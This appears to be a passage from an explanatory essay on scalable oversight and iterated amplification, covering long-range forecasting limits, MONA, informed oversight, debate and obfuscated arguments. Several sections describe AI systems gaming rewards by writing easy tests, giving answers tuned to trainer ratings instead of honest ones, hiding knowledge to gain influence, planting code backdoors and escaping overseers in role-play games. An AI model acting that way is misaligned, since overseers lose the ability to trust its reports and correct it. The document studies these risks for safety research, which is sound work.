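| 64% | 60% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

An overseer that moved from 16% to 36% would choose correctly 70% of the time instead of 63%. A city that makes hundreds of such choices should want that improvement, although it can't rely on any single choice being correct.

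The numbers can also be better than this when the plans share their risks. Nobody can foresee a recession in 2041, but one that reduced ridership equally under both designs would not change which is better. The relevant limit is on how well the difference between the plans can be predicted, which may be easier or harder than predicting the outcome of either one.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is for most questions. The time of a solar eclipse in 2056 has almost no remaining variance, while the city's largest employer in that year may have a lot. People can also be far below the ceiling because they haven't worked out what follows from the information they have. Armstrong's students had everything they needed to calculate the thickness of the folded paper, but their guesses were far too low. Amplification could help a great deal with questions like that.

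The argument assumes that I is fixed. If components can run experiments or gather new data, I grows and the remaining variance falls on average. The city could run an express bus along the planned route for a year and count the passengers. A component that proposes such a test may be more useful than a hundred that each offer another estimate. But the trial would show only how people travel during that year, not the effects that take thirty years to develop.

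### Checking the overseer

A forecaster is *calibrated* if 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is easy to check when the outcomes are known soon. Suppose an overseer gives each of 100 independent plans a 90% chance of success when the true rate is 80%. About 80 will succeed, give or take 4, so the shortfall from 90 would usually be noticeable.

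Thirty-year forecasts made today for the 100 plans can't be checked until 2056. Ten rounds of training, each correcting the mistakes of the previous one, would take three centuries. The outcomes also won't be independent, because all 100 plans will have gone through the same recessions, elections and inventions. A thousand forecasts that come due in the same year may provide only a few separate tests of whether the overseer understands how cities change.

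Old forecasts are of limited help. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a study the foundation commissioned on forecasts of ten years or more, but the results were difficult to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if a government agency stops reliably measuring the relevant variable. Trainers could write better questions now, but they would still have to wait for the outcomes before they could score the forecasts.

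### The optimizer's curse

An overseer whose estimates are right on average will still tend to overrate the plan it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overseer will choose the plan with the most favorable error, and its estimate will be too high by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three plans and about 3.2 with a thousand.

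Even if the plans are not equally good, the estimate for the highest-rated plan will not be too low on average. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing that plan with the one that is truly best. The highest-rated plan has an estimate at least as high as the best plan's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best plan's overestimate averages zero, so the highest-rated plan's must average zero or more.

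The effect shrinks as the plans become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average overestimate of 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes that figure to an error in their simulation and raises it to 0.54. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the corrected average is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

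Errors that affect every plan equally, such as an overestimate of the city's growth, neither change the ranking nor cause the curse. Averaging many component judgments reduces the curse, but it doesn't remove mistakes about a particular plan that all the components share. Training a model to maximize the overseer's approval makes the curse worse, because the model in effect compares far more than ten plans.

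The curse also favors plans whose estimates are unreliable. If half of the ten plans have errors with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the winner will usually come from that half. Estimates for 2056 are less reliable than estimates for next year, so an overseer who takes every estimate at face value will tend to choose plans with large estimated benefits in the distant future. This is the opposite of measurability bias, but an overseer could have both, ignoring distant effects that have no estimate and overrating those that have one.

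Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which here means a view of how good such plans usually are. The weights depend on reliability, as they did when H combined an estimate of harm to a neighborhood with the record of comparable lines. Suppose plans are usually worth 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Plan A has an estimate of 10 with a typical error of 4, and plan B an estimate of 8 with a typical error of 1. Each plan then keeps only part of its lead over the average:

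Plan A: 5 + [4 / (4 + 16)] × (10 − 5) = 6.0

Plan B: 5 + [4 / (4 + 1)] × (8 − 5) = 7.4

Plan B is now ahead. If the prior and the error sizes are right, choosing this way removes the curse, so it would not affect an overseer that had reached the ceiling.

Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities should come from. This question is serious for thirty-year plans, because people normally learn the size of a forecaster's errors from past results. He instead sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the plan that would still reach it if the estimates were badly wrong. If the city needs at least 6 points, the estimate for plan A can be off by (10 − 6)/4 = 1 typical error, and the estimate for plan B by (8 − 6)/1 = 2, so B is safer. If the city needs 9 points, only plan A has any margin. This method doesn't require a prior, but it still requires a rough idea of how much less reliable one estimate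 is than another.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The best evidence on forecasts over decades comes from questions that Philip Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers at 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

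The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They compared people with a formula that always stated the rate at which such changes occurred over the period, a rate nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
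|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The formula's score is roughly the variance of the outcomes, so these figures roughly show how much of that variance people removed. At 25 years, the experts on nuclear weapons removed about half. Forecasters of border changes removed about a third at ten years and only an eighth at 25. These individuals probably removed less than the maximum possible, which could be much higher.

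The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. For borders, experts gave 37% to changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, and they did no better than non-experts. Long-range forecasting is therefore possible on some subjects, but a good record on one subject is little evidence of skill on another.

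Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warned that the questions were easy and the period was calm. A companion piece, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that the high scores may reflect both easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, so more careful thought might have helped. They also had to round to the nearest 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

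Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, the most accurate method was a more elaborate one that tries to merge the different things forecasters know, but at 25 years a simple average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialized knowledge still distinguishes forecasters at shorter range, while their disagreements at longer range may be mostly noise. If so, bringing many specialists together in a tree improves predictions less at the horizons where people most want help.

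We cannot tell from a single outcome which forecast of nuclear war was closer to the real risk. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war.

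A larger and more recent project has not yet run long enough to test long-range forecasts. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to consider risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, and the two groups had performed about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

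The organizers asked 172 questions in all. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions is related to people's long-term forecasts. Such a relation would help an overseer decide whom to trust. But equal scores over three years give no reason to prefer either group's view of the rest of the century, and even if one group had clearly won, it might have been better only at three-year questions.

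### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which, according to Epoch AI, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress, and expected AI to catch up around November 2026. It has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably already caught up.

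The comparison is indirect because superforecasters last took part in 2024 and so answered different questions from the latest models. A statistical adjustment has to make up for differences in difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the models are being compared with human results from a single point in time. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company adds that many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where quick access to data matters more than judgment, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually win by luck.

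Other comparisons are mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 ordinary commercial models were close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users, but well behind the site's professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems designed for forecasting. One such system, described in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, scored 71.0 on an adjusted scale where the superforecaster median was 70.9. The outcomes of its 400 questions were already known, so the answers may have leaked into its training or web searches. A review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, concludes that nobody has yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leakage or chance. One system's only test on questions that were still open covered 64 markets in less than two weeks of August 2025.

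A component judge in 2026 can probably forecast the next few months as well as a very good human forecaster, or nearly as well. These comparisons don't test judgments about decades. The human baseline dates from 2024 and the leading models are newer, so none of the comparisons includes a forecast that a current model made even three years ago. A system could still turn out to be accurate over decades, but nobody has checked whether accuracy over months carries over to such long periods.

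### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a *surrogate*, an earlier result that stands in for it. Blood pressure after two years might stand in for deaths after twenty. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good surrogate. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, the central condition is

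P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Once someone knows the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient received must not improve the prediction. The treatment's whole effect must pass through the surrogate.

Ridership after two years can be a poor surrogate for ridership after thirty. Suppose design A uses cheaper track that will wear out in fifteen years. Two lines with the same early ridership will then have different later ridership depending on their design, so the condition fails. An overseer would need to know about the track to notice this, because the early passenger counts don't reveal it.

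One surrogate will rarely capture everything, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a *surrogate index*. Researchers first use older data to estimate how a set of early results predicts the final outcome. They then apply that formula to the early results of a new experiment. Suppose the records of older rail lines suggest that

riders in year 30 = 0.8 × riders in year 2 + 0.3 × new homes near stations by year 2.

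Suppose design A would have 50,000 riders and 10,000 new homes after two years, giving it an index of 43,000, while design B would have 45,000 riders and 30,000 new homes, giving it an index of 45,000. B has the better long-run forecast even though it would have fewer riders at two years. This method suits amplification well because components could help choose the early results, collect them and look for long-run effects that bypass them.

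The index works only if the early results together capture the whole long-run effect and the old relation between early and late results holds in the new setting. A thirty-year relation has to come from transit lines that opened before 1997, when people worked and shopped differently. For ties between neighbors, there may be no old records at all. Training adds another difficulty, because a model that knows the formula can look for plans that raise the score by filling the area around the stations with homes nobody wants to live in.

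Surrogates raise the ceiling by adding two years of observations to I, and for many decisions that is the best improvement available. They don't remove the ceiling, because the overseer's final judgment is still a prediction about year 30 based on observations through year 2.

### Judging where a plan leaves people next year

Christiano has suggested that people could avoid forecasting the distant future directly by asking which plan would put them in a good position next year, rather than which plan leads to human flourishing over the coming centuries. A good position would include resources, safety and the freedom to change course. People who keep these can deal with later problems as they appear.

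This advice also makes sense for a city, which might prefer a design with room for longer platforms and little debt to one that looks slightly better in a forecast for 2056. The overseer then only has to know whether the city could cope with growth, not whether it will grow. Such a plan can also be better than any single forecast suggests, because the city will make its later decisions with information that does not exist yet.

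Deciding whether a position is good requires a forecast. Suppose the city can pay $50 million now for a strip of land that would let it add a second track. If there is a 30% chance that it will need the track, and having the land would then save $400 million, the land is worth $120 million today. If the chance is 10%, the land is worth $40 million and the city should not buy it. Chess programs also judge positions without playing out every game, but they can learn which positions are good from millions of finished games, and nobody has a comparable collection of finished thirty-year histories.

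Christiano conceded in 2020 that even the near-term judgment may be inaccessible, meaning that neither checking nor transfer would elicit it from a model. How good next year's position is depends on which technologies will be valuable, the political situation, and whether someone is manipulating the people who are judging. A plan can raise a bank balance by leaking important information, alienating an ally or taking on hidden debt. Hidden facts therefore remain a difficulty under the proposal, even though it reduces the difficulty of delay.

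One reader suggested a partial solution: measure how well people could pursue a wide range of goals, without first settling which goals are right. The reader acknowledged that nobody can directly observe this either, since it depends on what people could achieve if they tried things they won't try. Christiano agreed that having this measure would be progress, but thought it would still leave out some of what matters, such as protecting people's ability to think clearly about what they want.

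### Feedback after simulated hindsight

People usually rate an AI system's advice before they have acted on it, so the rating is partly a prediction of how the advice will turn out. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by telling a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer discovers the truth at home, after giving the rating. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) to address this problem. A model simulates what would happen if the person followed the advice, and the rater gives feedback after seeing the simulated result.

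Simulation can make feedback much better without any new observation of the world. The simulator has the television's specifications, and showing the customer a disappointing evening at home makes the consequence hard to overlook. In the equation above, this reduces the gap between the rating and E[Y | I].

However, a simulated result is still computed from I, so the first term does not change. For the rail line, the simulator would have to supply the facts about 2056 that the overseer lacks. It could produce fifty different futures, which would show the overseer how uncertain the outcome is. If it produces only one convincingly detailed future, the overseer may become more confident without being better informed. A developer can compare the results for the simulated television with real purchases within weeks, but has no such check on the simulated city.

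### Approval by foresight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives credit for early actions that lead to high rewards later. This lets it discover useful strategies that nobody taught it, but also multi-step tricks. A model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program may learn to write easy tests, because the program then passes. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2025 called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The training signal for each action is

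reward now + the overseer's approval of the action, given its likely future effects.

Later rewards no longer reinforce earlier actions. The overseer has to look ahead, but the system learns to take only actions that the overseer approves of at the time. Writing easy tests brings no benefit unless the overseer thinks they are a good idea.

MONA suits distant outcomes because training doesn't have to wait for them, and an amplified overseer could supply the foresight. The drawback is that the system can't learn from results that nobody foresaw. Where results arrive quickly, ordinary training could eventually discover that an odd-looking station layout works very well, while MONA would keep discouraging the layout until the overseer judged it differently. This drawback matters less for thirty-year outcomes, because no results would have arrived during training anyway. The system can still learn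 to make a single proposal look better than it is, so the overseer's mistakes still matter.

### What counts as a failure of amplification

Every overseer, whether a panel of experts, a prediction market or a single model that reads the whole file, has to judge thirty-year consequences from what it can learn now. It would be unfair to reject iterated amplification because a tree approves a line that later fails, when no one with the same information could have known. The method should be compared with what else a city could do with the same information, time and money.

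Suppose the available information, I, explains 36% of the variance in how well a line turns out. An expert who reads the whole file explains 30%, and an amplification tree given the same file explains 20%. Amplification accounts for the ten-point gap between the expert and the tree, perhaps because the question was divided badly or the components were biased. No method could explain the other 64%. Researchers can estimate the gap between tree and expert on questions that resolve within months, but it may be different at thirty years.

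Amplification also fails if it hides how uncertain the answer is. The line in the opening example had a score of 40, with a 40% chance of a bad result. If distillation drops the probabilities, as it can drop other caveats, the people at the top may mistake a risky choice for a safe one. Amplification may have worked perfectly even when the tree's answer is that there isn't enough evidence to choose between the designs.

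The overseer and the model may also have different information. The tree's judgment is limited by what its members can find out. A model that proposes a plan may have drawn on data that no component has read, or on patterns it picked up in training and has never put into words. If so, the model could predict some consequences of its plan better than the overseer could, even if the overseer made perfect use of the information it had.

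## Whether the overseer can know what the judged system knows

Suppose an overseer gives one transit design 60 points and another 50, and the city builds the first. Ten years later the ground under its central station sinks, and the repairs lower the design's value from 60 points to 40. If nobody could have predicted this, the overseer still made the best choice available. But suppose X, the model that proposed the design, had information showing that the ground would probably sink, and so could have predicted the value of 40. Training would still have led X to propose the design, because the overseer scored it at 60.

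The overseer makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second, training encourages X to look for more mistakes of this kind. The standard for an overseer is therefore relative. It doesn't have to foresee every consequence of a plan, only those that the system proposing the plan foresees. If I is the overseer's information and J is X's, the danger lies in plans for which

E[Y | I] − E[Y | J]

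is large. Here it is 20 points. (A model "knows" a fact, in this sense, if its predictions or plans depend on it, even if the model can't put the fact into words.)

### Informed oversight

Christiano called the task of closing this gap *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* defines it using the reward R(y) that the overseer gives for an action y and the action's value U(y) by the overseer's own standards. Training a system to maximize R is safe if R is an efficient estimate of U relative to that system, which roughly means that the system can't predict the estimate's errors.

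It is hard for an overseer to know what the system knows, even if the overseer is smarter. One of Christiano's early examples was plagiarism in art. A mediocre student can copy a painting from a forgotten catalog, and a much better artist may judge the copy to be original, because only the student knows where it came from.

An overseer might try to approve only the actions it understands. One reader objected that any action has many consequences people understand and many they don't, so this rule doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. Christiano instead required the overseer to understand what facts the model knows. He considered this narrower than fully understanding how the model works, but he did not think looking only for signs of bad intent was enough.

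*Towards formalizing universality* tries to define an overseer that would meet this requirement. It calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if the system is better informed than any simpler computation, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to that computation. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to gain three moves, one can ascribe to it the belief that three moves are worth a pawn.

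Christiano defined "better informed" by whose estimate an observer would trust. Suppose the overseer estimates that a design is worth 40 and X's behavior implies 60. If the overseer is better informed, someone who learns both numbers should also estimate 40. If they would move toward 60, X has information that the overseer lacks. The definition can't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact will make some estimates worse.

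No fixed overseer can be better informed than every possible computation. The definition of universality therefore lets the overseer's power grow with that of the computation it judges, ideally staying only slightly greater. Whether a system counts as universal also depends on the observer. For example, Christiano could not regard a debate judged by someone else as universal unless he believed that the judge knew everything he himself knew.

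He thought the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. He also thought that none of the candidates he listed, including HCH with tools for inspecting the trained model, was likely to be universal without a further mechanism.

### Knowledge gained by trial and error

Suppose X learned about the sinking ground by trying millions of formulas on the records of old construction sites and keeping the one that best predicted which sites would sink. The formula combines 300 measurements, with weights that match no concept in geology. H asks copies of X about the soil, the groundwater and the weight of the station, and gets a correct answer to each question. The site is safe by every rule geologists know. Nobody derived the formula from anything, so no chain of subquestions leads to it, and the only reason to trust it is that its predictions have been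 right.

People have knowledge like this too, such as the experienced planner's unexplained doubts about the central station. Christiano's examples include the intuitions that some code will be hard to maintain and that one tower of cards is steadier than another.

An amplified overseer doesn't always have to rediscover this knowledge. If H has the formula and the records, copies of X can test the formula on 200 sites that weren't used to choose it. If the formula is right about 180 of them, H has good reason to use it on similar sites. Christiano hoped that HCH could do the same for a program that reasons from unfamiliar axioms, by checking how well the axioms explain the data and then following the deductions.

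A detailed simulation is harder to use. If a program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, the simulation contains a great deal of information about them, but the overseer needs a way to get from the positions of atoms to facts such as "Alice is annoyed with Bob". A trained neural network is harder still, because its formula isn't written down separately, and the overseer first has to find out that the network is using one.

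### The answer that trainers will rate best

The overseer could simply ask X whether it expects any problem with the site. In 2020 Christiano explained why training might not produce an honest answer:

1. Trainers have to score every answer, including answers they can't check. They can reward correct answers to checkable questions, and plausible and consistent answers to the rest.
2. They calculate the score from things they can observe. A model that understands people and its own training can therefore learn to predict it.
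3. Such a model can replace any question with another one: "What answer will the trainers rate best?" Christiano called this the *instrumental policy*.
4. On checkable questions, the instrumental policy gives the correct answer. On the others, it gives the honest answer when trainers will rate that best, and a different answer when they won't. If its predictions are good, it scores at least as well as an honest model.
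5. An honest model needs extra machinery to turn what it has learned into statements that people understand. The instrumental policy only needs to swap one question for another, so it may be simpler, and training may find it first.

Suppose trainers ask ten questions about a transit plan and score each answer from 0 to 10. They can check nine of the answers, and both models get full marks on those. The tenth question is whether neighbors will lose touch with one another. X's best prediction is that they will. The honest model says so and gets 6, because the trainers see no evidence for it. The instrumental model says "there may be modest effects in both directions" and gets 8. The honest model averages 9.6 and the instrumental model 9.8, so training favors the instrumental model.

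A better overseer makes such cases rarer. It might find the evidence about the neighbors and give the honest answer the highest rating. But even if the overseer rated the honest answer best on every question, the two models would only score equally, and the trainers would have little control over which one they got.

The argument is weaker for a model that doesn't understand its trainers well, since it will predict their ratings badly. The instrumental policy also takes more computation, because it has to work out what is true and then what to report. Christiano saw some hope in this, and in using each version of a model to help check the next. He described the whole argument as informal and said there was a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would allow a solution. The search for a solution became the research programme on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues set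 out in 2021.

### When the missing information is dangerous

A model that keeps useful knowledge to itself may only be a missed opportunity. Christiano thought it would become dangerous under three conditions:

1. People care about facts that are inaccessible, in the sense defined earlier.
2. Inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage to whoever can use it.
3. Some AI systems can use it to gain influence, for example because they pursue long-term goals that are accessible.

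The third condition could hold by accident. A system trained to maximize its reward over the next 50 minutes might generalize to maximizing its reward over the next 50 years. It could then use everything it knows to pursue that goal, including what it can't or won't report. To compete with it, people using AI would need a plan that serves their own interests just as effectively, and would need to be able to recognize it.

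Christiano wrote that using AI to promote human flourishing seems to require one particular quantity to be accessible, while "danger just requires anything to be accessible". Suppose there are 20 possible long-term goals, including human flourishing, and each independently has a 10% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one of the other 19 is accessible is then 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%, compared with 10% for human flourishing. These numbers are invented, and the goals' chances would not really be independent. An accessible goal is also dangerous only if gaining influence helps to achieve it and somebody builds a system that pursues it, whether on purpose or not.

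### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

Instead of asking one model for its reasons, an overseer can use *debate*, a method closely related to amplification in which two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides who won. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, contrasted passing subtasks to a model with having two models each make a proposal and criticize the other's. The hope is that an honest debater can show the judge the exact step where a false argument goes wrong.

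In 2020 Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported tests of this idea with human debaters, human judges and physics problems. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguity, but couldn't fix what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate.

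Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it has factors with a reliable test that doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater picks a number N and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below N and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring RSA-2048 to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere, without saying where.

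A judge could probably detect this trick, because checking the honest proof is clearly easier than factoring the number. But the method works more generally. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each in the same way. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 statements, one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

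Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics problems they studied, and honest arguments didn't look very different. Two honest argument trees had about 30 statements each with less than half the tree written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favor the honest side. An experienced physicist might sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspiciously messy way, but would find it hard to justify that feeling to a judge who hasn't solved hundreds of similar problems.

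Amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained that the equivalent is a decomposition containing subquestions that the model can't answer. A tree that uses such a decomposition might reach a wrong conclusion. The overseer can't always distinguish it from a tree with a good decomposition and a right conclusion without examining every branch, which distillation was supposed to make unnecessary.

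Writing out the full argument isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short in a form an AI system can follow can be far too long in a form people can judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be supported by either kind of argument.

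An honest author can also make mistakes that are hard to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that when training rewards work for passing human review, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is the main theoretical response. In its protocol, one AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong.

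The estimator therefore never has to find the mistake. Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover declares one of these probabilities too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time. Once in ten it has picked the false subclaim and loses 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

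so obfuscation earns it nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can win on average with a comparable amount of computation, even if the argument is obfuscated.

An argument is suitable only if the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up and the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is then 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If the conclusion instead depends on 81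 steps all being right, as in the tree described earlier, ρ is 81.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is safe but limits how useful the result is. Barnes did not think the result should greatly change anyone's view of the problem, because an overseer could always be safe by rejecting every suspicious argument. She thought the difficulty was recognizing the honest ones. Stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but nobody knows how often the questions people care about have enough.

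Two further assumptions matter for distant outcomes. The first is that the estimator has access to the same abilities as the prover. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a prover with private knowledge, such as a formula for sinking ground that the estimator can't use. The second is that human judgment at the bottom of the argument is correct. If people consistently underrate the loss of ties between neighbors, a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake. The result is purely mathematical. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability.

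### Learning the prior

Debate and amplification verify conclusions by reasoning step by step, so they are poorly suited to knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano named "learning the prior", also called imitative generalization, as one attempt to address this limitation.

Ordinary machine learning finds a model that fits the data and hopes that it will also work on new questions. Learning the prior instead searches for a set of notes, z, that would help a person make the predictions. With questions x and known answers y, it looks for the notes that maximize

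log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The first term is how plausible a person finds the notes before looking at the data. The second is how much probability the person gives to the correct answers when using the notes. The person then uses the best notes to answer questions that nobody can check, and a model learns to imitate those answers.

Suppose a person has records of 50 stations and two sets of notes about crowding. The first set explains crowding by the width of the stairs. The person gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand and, using it, gives each correct answer a probability of 80%. The second set relies on a coincidence in the stations' names. It raises the 80% to 85%, but its prior probability is one in a billion. The better fit favors the second set by a factor of (0.85/0.80)⁵⁰, or about 21, while the priors favor the first by a factor of a million. The notes about stairs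 therefore have a much higher posterior probability, and they are also more likely to work on a new station.

If this worked, X's knowledge about sinking ground would become notes that H could read and use. But notes containing everything a large model has learned could be too long for anyone to read. People would then need amplification or debate to evaluate them, and the obfuscated arguments problem could return. The search might also find notes that mislead their readers. For effects that appear after thirty years, there may be few known answers to fit the notes to.

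### Oversight games with known winners

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger AI system. They had language models play four games, each with one side acting as the overseer, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the ratings in a particular game are E for the overseer and F for its opponent, the overseer wins with probability

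1 / (1 + 10^((F − E)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins one time in eleven, or about 9%. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answers they prefer. They then estimated how rating in each game depends on general ability. The table shows the overseer's estimated success rate when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

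| Game | What the overseer has to do | What decides the winner | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy | The secretly assigned roles | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing both | The dataset's answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Tests of the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | A third model's ruling | 9.4% |

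Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the results for the other games but barely above chance, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in most versions of the debate game, while stronger debaters did not become more deceptive. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

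These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as amplification builds each overseer from the last. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when they have equal general ability, and each gains one game point for each point of general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into two 200-point steps gives each step a 24% chance of success, or about 6% for both, so nesting lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives the overseer a 600-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 76% of the time, and two steps about 83%. Nesting helps if the task favors the overseer, which nobody has shown for judging long-term plans.

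Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming the steps are independent. They also told the models to act deceptively instead of training them to. The games have known winners, like the tasks in the decomposition experiments, so researchers can count how often the overseer fails. But an overseer judging a thirty-year plan would record a success if it missed what X knows.

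### Christiano's verdict and the replies

Christiano concluded in 2020 that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a scalable solution on its own. He expected a powerful model to acquire some inaccessible knowledge that the amplified overseer never produces. The distilled model learns only from the overseer's output, so it would not learn to report that knowledge either, though other AI systems could still act on it.

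He knew of no approach that made real progress on this problem, at least in theory, so he didn't see it as a special weakness of amplification. Amplification could still close other gaps between people and the systems they train, such as those in speed and experience. He considered it by far the best concrete strategy available, but thought there was a significant chance the eventual solution would look completely different.

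One reader asked Christiano whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification. He said he hadn't, and that he was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he suspected would be hard for other methods too. When the reader also asked for examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce, Christiano returned to the question of how good a position an action leaves people in. The answer could depend on features inside a model that only trial and error has validated, like the formula for the sinking ground.

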